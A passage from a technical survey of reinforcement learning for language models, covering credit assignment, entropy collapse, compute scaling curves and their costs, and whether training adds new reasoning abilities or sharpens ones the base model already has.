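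The averages become less reliable as attempts get longer. *InT* (2026) warns that over hundreds of steps, noise can overwhelm the signal. For example, if one good step raises the chance of success from 50% to 52%, it would take about 5,000 attempts with the step and 5,000 without it for that difference to be twice the typical random error. This is a problem for a model that works for hours on a piece of software, because it takes many steps and gets very few marks.

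### Getting more from a failure

One remedy is to score each step separately, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) did with a second model. A token's advantage was then the sum of the adjusted scores for its own step and all later ones. If the adjusted scores for three steps are +1, +0.5 and −1.5, their tokens get advantages of 0, −1 and −1.5, so the later steps are penalized most. But this method requires training the scoring model, and that model's mistakes become part of the training signal. Many researchers are working on alternatives. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, includes 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026.

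Another remedy uses information that checkers already produce. When a program crashes, the computer usually reports the kind of error and the line where it happened. GRPO reduces this report to a reward of zero. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) feed the report back to the model. Distillation normally means training a model to imitate a stronger one. Here, the stronger model is the same model after it has seen the report.

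In one of their examples, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is that the list should not include n. The software then calculates how likely the model would have been to write each token of its original answer if it had known this. Each token's advantage is

log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

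If "+ 1" had a probability of 80% before the feedback and 10% after it, its advantage is log(0.1/0.8), or −2.1. A token whose probability stays at 95% has an advantage of zero. Training therefore makes the mistake less likely and leaves the rest of the answer unaffected. The method adds little computing time, because calculating probabilities for existing text is much faster than writing a new attempt.

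On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 48.8% when trained with this method and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. The method reached GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. Its advantage was larger for bigger models, which are better at using feedback.

The method can help even when the checker gives only a mark, because a successful attempt from the same group can serve as feedback for the failed ones. It averaged 70.2% on science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. But after five hours of training, GRPO did better on biology with both models that Hübotter and colleagues tested. When the checker gives only a mark, the method needs at least one success in the group, so on its own it can't help with problems the model always fails.

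Error reports do not always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a test on KernelBench, where models write fast code for graphics chips. Self-distillation scored 26.3% with feedback from running the code and 30.4% without it, and the version with feedback did worse in all three runs. The reports may not have helped because the ordinary score can reflect how fast the code runs as well as whether it works.

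Other methods have the model revise its work. InT uses the model's proposed corrections to its own reasoning, and *MulFeRL* (2026) has the model try again after reading written feedback. All these methods can extract more than one bit of information from a failure, so each gain could take less training. They depend on accurate feedback and a model that can understand it.

### The loss of variety

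As training makes successful attempts more likely, the model's answers become more alike. Researchers measure this with entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and zero when the model is certain of one. For a single choice among tokens,

entropy = −Σ p log p

where *p* is the probability of each token. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give 0.69, and a 99% favorite with one alternative gives 0.06.

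Low entropy is a problem for GRPO because eight nearly identical attempts will usually get the same score. Low entropy also makes the model less likely to discover a new method. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy tends to be high at words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however", and when a model checks or corrects its own work.

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. Without measures to preserve it, entropy fell sharply at the start and then declined gradually towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. The last two-thirds of training brought less than 7% of the gain.

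They found that a simple equation related the score *R* to the entropy *H*:

R = −a·e^H + b

The values of *a* and *b* depend on the model and its training data. If *a* is 20 and *b* is 65, for example, the score is 29% at an entropy of 0.6, 38% at 0.3 and 43% at 0.1. When entropy reaches zero, e^H is 1 and the score is b − a, or 45%. The model then has no variety left to lose, so the equation predicts that its score can't rise any further. Cui and colleagues fitted the equation to the first 36 steps of training and used it to predict the final scores of Qwen models, with a typical error of 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming. Three training algorithms, including GRPO, produced the same curve.

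The equation does not show that low entropy causes the plateau, because a model that has learned what it can from a set of problems would also become more certain of its answers. Cui and colleagues note that experiments with other models, or with attempts that did not come from the model being trained, have shown different patterns, so the relation may not be universal.

They also explained why entropy falls. Rewarding a token that is already likely makes the model more certain, while rewarding an unlikely one makes it less certain. A reasonably good model's likely tokens tend to be right, so most rewards lower entropy. A tiny fraction of tokens causes most of this effect. In the first step of one run, the link between probability and reward was nearly 1,900 times as strong as average in the 0.02% of tokens where it was strongest.

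Rewarding the model for high entropy did not solve the problem. More variety is useful only if some of the extra attempts are good. A weak reward had little effect, a strong one made entropy rise out of control, and a carefully chosen one kept entropy steady without improving the score. Keeping the model close to its starting point also preserved entropy, but the scores got worse.

More targeted remedies did better. GRPO normally lets one update multiply a token's probability by at most 1.2, so a token at 1% can reach only 1.2%, while one at 90% can go almost to certainty. DAPO's "clip-higher" raises the limit to 1.28, which gives unlikely tokens more room to grow. Cui and colleagues instead restrain the few tokens that reduce entropy most. Of their two methods, Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises large changes to them. The table gives average scores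 on seven mathematics tests.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

When entropy had levelled off under plain GRPO, it was still more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. The larger model gained 6.4 points and the smaller one only 2. Cui and colleagues think this is because the larger model had more unused potential from pre-training. The ceiling their equation predicts therefore seems to depend partly on how training handles variety, and a better method can raise it.

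Without such measures, long training can make a model less likely to find a right answer when it is given many attempts. In the experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, the average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A model can also become more certain without becoming more accurate. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the models that lost the most entropy were the worst at judging how likely they were to be right.

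## How one training run levels off, and what further gains cost

Before paying for a longer training run, a developer wants to know how much further the score can rise. Khatri and colleagues tried to find a way to predict this. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour). DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 100,000 GPU-hours on an older type of chip.

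### The curve of a single run

Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues kept 1,000 of the problems out of training. Every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of these, and its average pass rate gave one point on a curve. The formula that fitted the points best was a sigmoid, which looks like a stretched S when the compute axis is logarithmic:

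R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- *C* is the compute used so far, and *R* is the pass rate at that point.
- *R₀* is the pass rate at the start.
- *A* is the ceiling.
- *C_mid* is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain.
- *B* sets how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint.

For example, a run might start at a pass rate of 0.30, with a ceiling of 0.61, a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours and an exponent *B* of 1. Its pass rate would be 0.455 after 1,000 GPU-hours, 0.582 after 10,000 and 0.607 after 100,000. The first 1,000 hours add 15.5 percentage points, the next 9,000 add 12.7, and the next 90,000 add 2.5. The pass rate keeps rising toward the ceiling, but almost nobody would pay for the last 90,000 hours.

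Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run, and it predicted a ceiling of 64.5%. Scores in the second half stayed close to the predicted curve and flattened near 65%. According to the fitted values, the run had made 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000, so the second half added about a twentieth of the total improvement.

The estimated ceiling depends heavily on the choice of formula. Researchers usually describe pre-training with a power law, which here would be R = A − D/C^B, where *D* is a constant. Fitted to the same first half, the power law gave a ceiling of 100%, which would mean the model eventually solves everything. When Khatri and colleagues left out the points before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 74%, while the sigmoid's stayed at 64.5%. The two formulas are nearly identical late in a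 run, so their ceilings differ mainly because of how they treat the early part.

Most of the fits leave out about the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the score rises quickly. In most of the experiments, the model took roughly that long to go through all the problems once. A run of 16,000 GPU-hours therefore went through them about ten times.

### What moves the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues combined the best methods they found into a recipe called ScaleRL, then tried it with different settings and with a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout. When they ran the same version three times, the fitted ceilings varied by up to 1.5 points either way, so they treated differences of less than two points as noise.

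| Version of ScaleRL | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Exponent *B* | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8-billion-parameter model | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| 2,048 attempts per update instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Attempts of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

Model size made the biggest difference. Scout, the larger model, passed the smaller model's score with one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Larger batches and longer attempts also raised the score at which training levels off, but they slowed improvement at first. A developer who compared the versions after a short trial would therefore choose the one with the lower final score.

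Before settling on the recipe, Khatri and colleagues found two other choices that had a large effect on the ceiling, one of which was numerical precision. One program writes the attempts and another updates the weights, and rounding makes them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Training depends on the ratio between these probabilities. If one program computes 50% and the other 52%, the ratio is 1.04 even though the model has not changed. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

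The other was the loss type, the rule that turns scores into changes to the model's weights. Under GRPO and DAPO, a token from a successful attempt drops out of the update once its probability has risen by the maximum allowed. A newer rule, CISPO, limits how much the token counts but keeps it in the update. CISPO and another alternative, GSPO, had much higher ceilings than DAPO.

Other choices mainly affected speed. These included how to average over attempts of different lengths, whether to divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group or of the whole batch, and how to discourage very long answers. PipelineRL lets the model keep writing attempts while other chips update the weights. It reached a similar ceiling sooner because fewer chips were idle.

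Removing any one improvement from the finished recipe had surprisingly little effect on the ceiling. In runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, all the reduced versions came within the two-point margin of error of the full recipe, although most were slower. Even the change in precision made little difference to the small model once the other improvements were in place, though it still helped Scout. This suggests that the original 52% ceiling came largely from faults in the method that several changes could fix. The 61% ceiling probably depends more on the model and the problems, since it rose to 71% with a better model.

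These results also complicate the entropy equation from Cui and colleagues, because entropy alone did not determine how well a model would do. The small-batch and large-batch runs lost entropy at almost exactly the same rate per step, but the large-batch run scored much better on outside tests.

### Why the middle of a run looks like a straight line

Developers often report curves with no sign of a ceiling. Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes log-linear growth on the training problems as the number of training steps increased. Both pass@1 and pass@16 grew in this way, and accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks that the model had not practised. The simplest log-linear law is

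R = R_ref + b × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

where *R_ref* is the score at some reference amount of compute, *C_ref*, and *b* is the gain from each tenfold increase. This line has no ceiling.

Meta's result is compatible with a sigmoid, because the middle of a sigmoid is almost straight on a logarithmic axis. The table compares three invented curves. The first is the illustrative run from above. The second starts at the same point but has a ceiling of 80%, a midpoint of 3,000 GPU-hours and an exponent of 0.72. The third is a straight line that touches the first curve at 1,000 GPU-hours.

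| GPU-hours | Sigmoid, ceiling 61% | Sigmoid, ceiling 80% | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40.3% | 40.8% | 40.1% |
| 1,000 | 45.5% | 45.6% | 45.5% |
| 2,000 | 50.7% | 51.4% | 50.9% |
| 10,000 | 58.2% | 65.2% | 63.3% |
| 100,000 | 60.7% | 76.3% | 81.2% |

Between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours, the three curves stay within 0.7 points of each other, and scores from a real run could easily vary by that much. By 100,000 GPU-hours, they are more than 20 points apart. Someone with only the early scores could not tell whether the ceiling was 61%, 80% or higher.

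Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, showed this with real training runs. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both formulas to the scores from the first 200 steps, and on average each formula explained more than 99% of the variation. They then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the log-linear formula's straight line. The mixed run levelled off towards a ceiling, so the log-linear formula increasingly overestimated its scores.

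The forecasts were fairly accurate for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but less accurate for programming and planning. Khatri and colleagues had measured progress on problems of the same kind as those in training, where forecasting is probably easier.

Cheng and colleagues also explain mathematically why both formulas fit. In their simplified account, a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Once its execution stops improving, its score depends on how often it chooses a strategy that works. They prove that both formulas stay close to the true curve while this probability changes only a little. The largest possible error grows with the square of the change and stays below one percentage point for changes up to about 30 points. The proof covers training on a single problem that helps with the test problems, so it explains the shape of the curve better than it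 predicts any particular run.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, that a run must be long enough to approach its ceiling before anyone can reliably estimate that ceiling. They derived the log-linear law as an approximation to the sigmoid before it flattens, and most of their runs stopped before that point. Khatri and colleagues' longest run did approach its ceiling, because it continued to about nine times its midpoint.

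Meta also measured compute in training steps, which may not all use the same amount. It penalised Muse Spark for thinking too long. On some tests, including the AIME, the model first improved by writing longer solutions, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later began to write more again. If attempts get longer, each step uses more compute, so a straight line plotted against steps will flatten when plotted against compute.

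### How the base model affects the return

Shen and colleagues used chess to study how pre-training affects what reinforcement learning can add, because they could train many small models with little compute and check every move. Their language models, which had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters, learned from human games, then written-out lines of play, and finally chess puzzles. A model scored 1 on a puzzle only if it found every correct move.

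The researchers described each run with two numbers: its score at a fixed amount of reinforcement learning and its gain from each further tenfold increase. Both depended on pre-training. Models that were better at predicting moves in human games after pre-training scored higher after reinforcement learning, and the two rankings matched almost perfectly when the researchers compared models at larger amounts of compute. Models that had seen more games gained more from each tenfold increase.

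The two effects reinforce each other. For example, a weak base model might score 40% at the reference level and gain 5 points from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, while a stronger one scores 50% and gains 8. After 100 times as much training, the weak model would score 50%, which is where the stronger one started, and the stronger one would score 66%.

Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a test with mathematical text. They took 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, saved between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pre-training. The later versions scored higher and also improved faster. Rush reports similar evidence from a commercial coding model in *A technical report on Composer 2*. The company Cursor gave an existing base model more pre-training on code, and Rush finds that better prediction led to better results from reinforcement learning.

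When a run flattens, it may therefore be time to improve the base model. Shen and colleagues used their fitted law to estimate how best to divide compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. They estimated that reinforcement learning should get about 20% of the total for a chess model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. The share rises with the budget because further pre-training brings smaller and smaller gains. These percentages come from small chess models and a formula without a ceiling, so they may not apply to a large general model.

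### Ord's estimate of the price

For several years, developers got most of their gains from larger pre-training runs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the increase in their size between OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-4 at a factor of a million, with little growth since. Reinforcement learning became the new way to use computing power to make models more capable.

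In November 2025, Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that improving a model through reinforcement learning takes a very large amount of compute. He estimated that the factor by which reinforcement learning compute must grow is the square of the factor by which inference compute must grow for the same gain. A gain that takes 100 times more inference compute therefore takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute, and ten times more training helps about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens.

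The estimate relies on two charts of AIME scores that OpenAI published with o1, each covering roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes four tenfold increases in compute instead of two.

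Ord checked this against a later chart covering both o1 and o3, in which the score rises from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grows 10,000-fold. For a gain from 20% to 80%, a literal reading of the first pair of charts gives a factor of about 4,300, and the later chart gives about 7,400. The figure of 10,000 for that gain is therefore a rounded estimate, but the difference does not change the conclusion.

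Two comparisons between models gave similar results. With roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, o3 reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. On two other tests, GPT-5 reached the same scores as o3 with a third of the tokens. This would fit another tenfold increase in training, but Ord had no published figure for that increase and inferred it from the pattern, so the GPT-5 comparison adds little evidence for the pattern.

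Ord also made a much bolder estimate. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training, which he considers equivalent to 1,000 times more inference compute. Squaring the 1,000 gives a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning for one such step. This result depends heavily on how pre-training is converted to inference. If a tenfold increase in training replaces a fifteenfold increase in search, as Jones's Hex experiments, which Ord cites, suggest, the 1,000 becomes about 225 and the millionfold increase becomes about 50,000-fold.

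### Why the early gains were cheap

The small gain per unit of compute mattered little while reinforcement learning used only a tiny share of the total. Khatri and colleagues put the compute for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of that used in pre-training. Ord calculates how the compute needed for a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning changes as this share grows. In the table, pre-training uses 1 unit of compute.

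| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Each row has ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one before. The first tenfold increase adds 9% to the total, but once reinforcement learning equals pre-training, the next one multiplies the total by 5.5. After that, each tenfold increase multiplies the total by nearly ten.

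In July 2025, xAI published a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had reached this point. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to it. He estimated that developers had already increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while no more than doubling the total cost of training. They could not repeat this, because another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. He therefore expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning, from increases of 10 or 100 times, before cheap gains from reinforcement learning ended.

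Actual spending could rise earlier than the table suggests. In its cost estimates, the research organisation Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of a chip's theoretical speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training, because much of the time is spent generating attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently. At the midpoints of these ranges, the same amount of calculation costs twice as much in reinforcement learning as in pre-training. If the two stages used equal compute, pre-training would cost 1 unit of money and reinforcement learning 2. Ten times more reinforcement learning would then raise the total cost from 3 units to 21, a factor of 7.

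### Objections to the estimate

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts with missing numbers. The November version of his essay partly answers this by including a copy of the o1 charts with relative compute marked on the axes. The more serious problem is that one company's early models may not be typical. OpenAI had little reason to use compute efficiently when reinforcement learning was such a small part of the cost.

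Better methods can make performance rise faster with compute. In results from Khatri and colleagues cited by Epoch AI, ScaleRL improved more than twice as much as GRPO for the same increase in compute. Their runs were much smaller than those for o1 and o3, so the comparison shows only that the method can make a large difference. Developers have also used much of the extra compute to train models on new kinds of tasks, and scores on a mathematics competition would not reflect most of that improvement.

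In the discussion of the essay, readers questioned whether training and inference compute can replace each other at a fixed rate. Extra thinking time eventually stops helping, and reinforcement learning can raise the level at which this happens. If Ord's rate held everywhere, a model with 10,000 times less reinforcement learning could catch up by writing 100 times as much. That may be true on problems both models can solve, but the weaker model will probably never solve some harder ones. Epoch AI agrees that training has enabled tasks that no amount of inference compute could have achieved before. It also accepts Ord's point that these tasks usually require long outputs, so users still have to pay for the thinking after the developer has paid for the training.

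Readers also disputed the explanation for the shallow slope. Ord links the slope to how little information a right-or-wrong mark contains. He estimates that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each calculation as pre-training does. However, on a logarithmic chart, a constant disadvantage would only shift the line to the right. The disadvantage would have to grow during training to make the line less steep.

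Longer answers could have this effect. R1-Zero's answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If answer length rises in proportion to the number of steps, total compute rises with the square of that number. Using 100 times as much compute then gives only ten times as many steps, and the line becomes half as steep. Limiting answer length would reduce the slowdown. A larger supply of problems would also help, since part of the slowdown may come from practising on the same ones too often.

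Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability also falls over time, by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. On the research-level mathematics test FrontierMath, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million to match that score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate close to the lower end of Epoch's range.

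At those rates, a task that becomes 100 times more expensive because the model thinks longer would return to its old price in two to three years. Epoch AI warns that the trend may slow, and that small models trained to imitate large ones often do better on tests than in ordinary use. Some spending on inference can also bring lasting improvement if the results become training data, as Branwen proposed.

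Until prices fall, whether longer thinking is worth paying for depends largely on the value of the work. Few people who pay $20 a month for a chatbot would pay $20,000 a month for one that thinks 1,000 times longer, but a company might if the model did work that would otherwise take several engineers.

### What 2026 has shown so far

Few developers publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, and Cursor has given one of the clearest accounts. In early 2026, *Introducing Composer 1.5* reported that Cursor had trained the same base model as its first coding model with 20 times as much reinforcement learning. Post-training used more compute than pre-training. Scores on Cursor's own set of real programming problems kept rising, with the largest gains on difficult tasks.

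This fits Ord's arithmetic, though it also shows that gains can continue after reinforcement learning has overtaken pre-training in compute. If the two were equal after the 20-fold increase, reinforcement learning had previously used one-twentieth as much compute as pre-training. Counting pre-training as 1 unit, the total would have risen from 1.05 units to 2, less than double. Composer 1.5 was therefore still in the phase when scaling up reinforcement learning added relatively little to total compute. Another 20-fold increase would raise the total from 2 units to 21, more than ten times as much.

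Other reports from the year also describe continuing gains. AI industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that increases in reinforcement learning compute were producing major improvements, as they had predicted the previous June. Muse Spark's smooth curves appeared in April. These reports are consistent with Ord's forecast of one or two more jumps, but they fit less well with his remark that reinforcement learning was nearing its effective limit.

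Ord's prediction that cheap gains would end is harder to check. A developer already spending most of its budget on reinforcement learning would have to scale it up another 10 or 100 times. It would also have to publish the costs and separate the effect of the extra compute from that of a better base model, new problems and improved methods. Models can keep improving through those other changes even if Ord is right about the cost of scaling up the same training.

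### The cost of longer tasks

The estimates so far mostly concern problems that a model can complete in a single answer. Longer tasks use more tokens for each graded attempt. A budget of one billion tokens covers a million attempts of 1,000 tokens each, but only 1,000 attempts of a million tokens each. If each problem needs a group of 16 attempts, those 1,000 attempts cover 62 problems, and many of the groups may provide no training signal.

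Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on each attempt from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, which made the longest attempts 2.3 times as long. The run then needed 4.4 times as much compute to make half of its total gain. It improved more slowly at first but levelled off at a higher performance, so the extra length was worth the added compute in a long enough run.

Some tasks also take hours no matter how many chips the developer has. An agent working on a program has to write some code, run it, read the result and decide what to do next. More chips can run more attempts at once, but the steps within each attempt still have to happen in order. If each attempt takes eight hours and every update needs a new set of attempts, 1,000 updates will take 333 days.

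PipelineRL shortens the wait, because the weights can change while an attempt is in progress. Khatri and colleagues let the updates get up to eight steps ahead of the attempts. With eight-hour tasks, this would permit about one update an hour, so 1,000 updates would take 42 days. Their longest run used 7,400 updates, which would take about ten months at that rate. A developer that could not wait so long would have to get more improvement from each update, for example by using more attempts or by marking each attempt at several points.

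## Whether training adds new abilities or sharpens existing ones

Longer runs cost more and more, and how much they can improve a model depends on what the training does to it. Reinforcement learning might only increase how often a model produces solutions it already finds occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts could then become reliable at it, but after that it would learn nothing more from that problem. Improvement would stop once the model was reliable on every problem it could occasionally solve at the start. For improvement to continue, training on current problems must also enable the model to solve some harder ones at least occasionally in the next round.

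No sharp line separates adding a new ability from sharpening an existing one. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so a base model could write any proof by luck. But if it gives each token of a 500-token proof a 90% chance, the whole proof will appear about once in 10²³ attempts. In practice, researchers treat an ability as new if the base model never shows it in as many attempts as they can run, often between 64 and 1,024 per problem.

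### Pass@k curves that cross

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models trained with reinforcement learning with the models they started from. They gave each model up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Most were Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with pictures.

The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts.

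The trained models also solved almost no problems that their starting models could not. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a batch of 51 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not.

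The curves can cross because pass@1 depends on how often a model succeeds, while pass@256 depends mostly on how many problems it can solve at all. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 90 and no chance of solving the other 10. Training raises the chance to 60% on 70 of those 90 problems and lowers it to zero on the other 20. Pass@1 rises from 4.5% to 42%, but pass@256 falls from about 90% to 70%.

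Yue and colleagues followed one run on Omni-MATH, a collection of competition problems, with 2,000 problems for training and 821 new ones for testing.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
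| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, the model kept improving on the problems it was trained on but gained only three points on new ones. Meanwhile, the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell for both sets.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model's range limits what current training can achieve. Training is still far from that limit. The base model solved 69% of the new problems within 256 attempts, while none of the six training algorithms they tried raised the pass rate much above 28%. Sharpening alone could therefore more than double the pass rate if some method made all these occasional successes reliable.

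The limit also seems to come from the training method, not the size of the network. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model however many attempts each was given. Such solutions can contain reasoning that the smaller model would hardly ever produce by itself.

Yue and colleagues suggest that pre-training makes reinforcement learning possible but also limits it. There are vastly more possible texts than possible lines of play in Go, so a language model needs pre-training to find any solutions at all. But its attempts then stay close to what pre-training made likely. Attempts that differ more are mostly nonsense and score zero, so reinforcement learning pushes the model back towards answers that were already likely.

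### Luck, length and format

One correct answer in 1,024 attempts may not show any ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 1,024 tries. Wen and colleagues argue for checking the reasoning as well as the answer, and Cheng and colleagues note that this can change how the two models compare.

Yue and colleagues had expected this objection and read some of the reasoning. They looked at 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On 24 of them, at least one correct answer came from sound reasoning. The same was true of five out of six of the hardest AIME problems. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where lucky guesses are rare. Luck can explain part of the base models' lead in mathematics, but not the whole pattern.

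The comparison also depends on how much each model may write. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they had started from, all of which could already write out long reasoning. Yang divided each change in the pass rate into three parts:

- **Finishing** is the change from completing an answer before the tokens run out.
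- **Reliability** is the change from being right more often once finished.
- **Reach** is the gain on problems that the earlier model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the loss on problems where the reverse happened.

When answers were limited to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Yang then selected problems on which the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens, scoring 68% against the earlier models' 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the earlier models scored 80% on the same problems.

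In 16 of the 20 cases, the earlier model nearly always finished within the limit used in training. In those cases, reliability added an average of 3.2 points on physics problems, while finishing added only 0.2. Reach never added more than 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved. After more attempts or a closer reading, only five still fit that description, and the earlier model could solve most of the others.

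Yang's main physics set left out problems that a similar model never solved, which limited how many newly solved problems could appear. A harder set without this filter gave much the same result, with a reach of at most 1.8 points.

Short training can also seem to add new abilities when the untrained model is judged on only one answer per problem. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen math model got wrong before training and right afterwards. They had judged the untrained model on a single answer to each problem, generated by always choosing the most probable token. When they sampled 64 answers to each, the untrained model solved all 29 problems at least once. Its pass rate on them was already 23.5%, so training did not have to improve it much.

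In another small Qwen model, much of the early gain came from how the model presented its answers. Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They found that training had mainly strengthened features linked to arithmetic signs, line breaks and the start of a new step. When the researchers strengthened the same features in the untrained model, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning.

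Over another 2,000 steps of training, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so reasoning also improved, but later than formatting.

The choice of model matters too. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* describes how scores improved even though the rewards had nothing to do with whether answers were right. One possible explanation is that the training strengthened a habit Qwen models already had. They wrote code as part of their mathematical reasoning in about 65% of attempts before training on random rewards, and in more than 90% afterward. A method that improves a Qwen model may therefore do less for models without this habit, and most of the experiments in this debate use Qwen.

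### Longer training and rare successes

Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that much longer training can widen the range of problems a model can solve. They reported that their trained model solved some problems that its starting model had failed even with many attempts.

Yang's results for a later version, ProRL v2, give this only limited support. Under the 8,000-token limit used to train it, the model's entire gain on physics came from finishing answers within that limit. On three problems that its starting model got wrong every time, ProRL v2 was right in at least half of its attempts, and the reverse never happened. Across all 20 models, however, the number of training steps was almost unrelated to gains of this kind.

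Cheng and colleagues found that the starting success rate matters a lot. Besides their two Qwen runs, one on mathematics and one on mathematics and programming, they trained one of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma models on mathematics. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, before training and after 200 steps.

| Model and training | Test | Before training | After training |
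|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 27 | 25 |
| Qwen, mathematics | AIME 2025 (30) | 23 | 25 |
| Gemma, mathematics | AIME 2025 (30) | 20 | 18 |
| Qwen, mathematics | CodeContests (377) | 238 | 240 |
| Qwen, mathematics and programming | CodeContests (377) | 238 | 228 |
| Qwen, mathematics | BoxNet (100) | 34 | 51 |
| Gemma, mathematics | BoxNet (100) | 16 | 30 |

The large gains are on BoxNet, a planning task in which the model must move boxes to their targets. Qwen's pass rate there rose from 3.8% to 9.9% after training. Gemma's fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, but its correct answers were spread across nearly twice as many problems. The changes on the AIME are too small to mean much, since three of Qwen's four gains and losses there depended on between one and three correct answers in 1,024.

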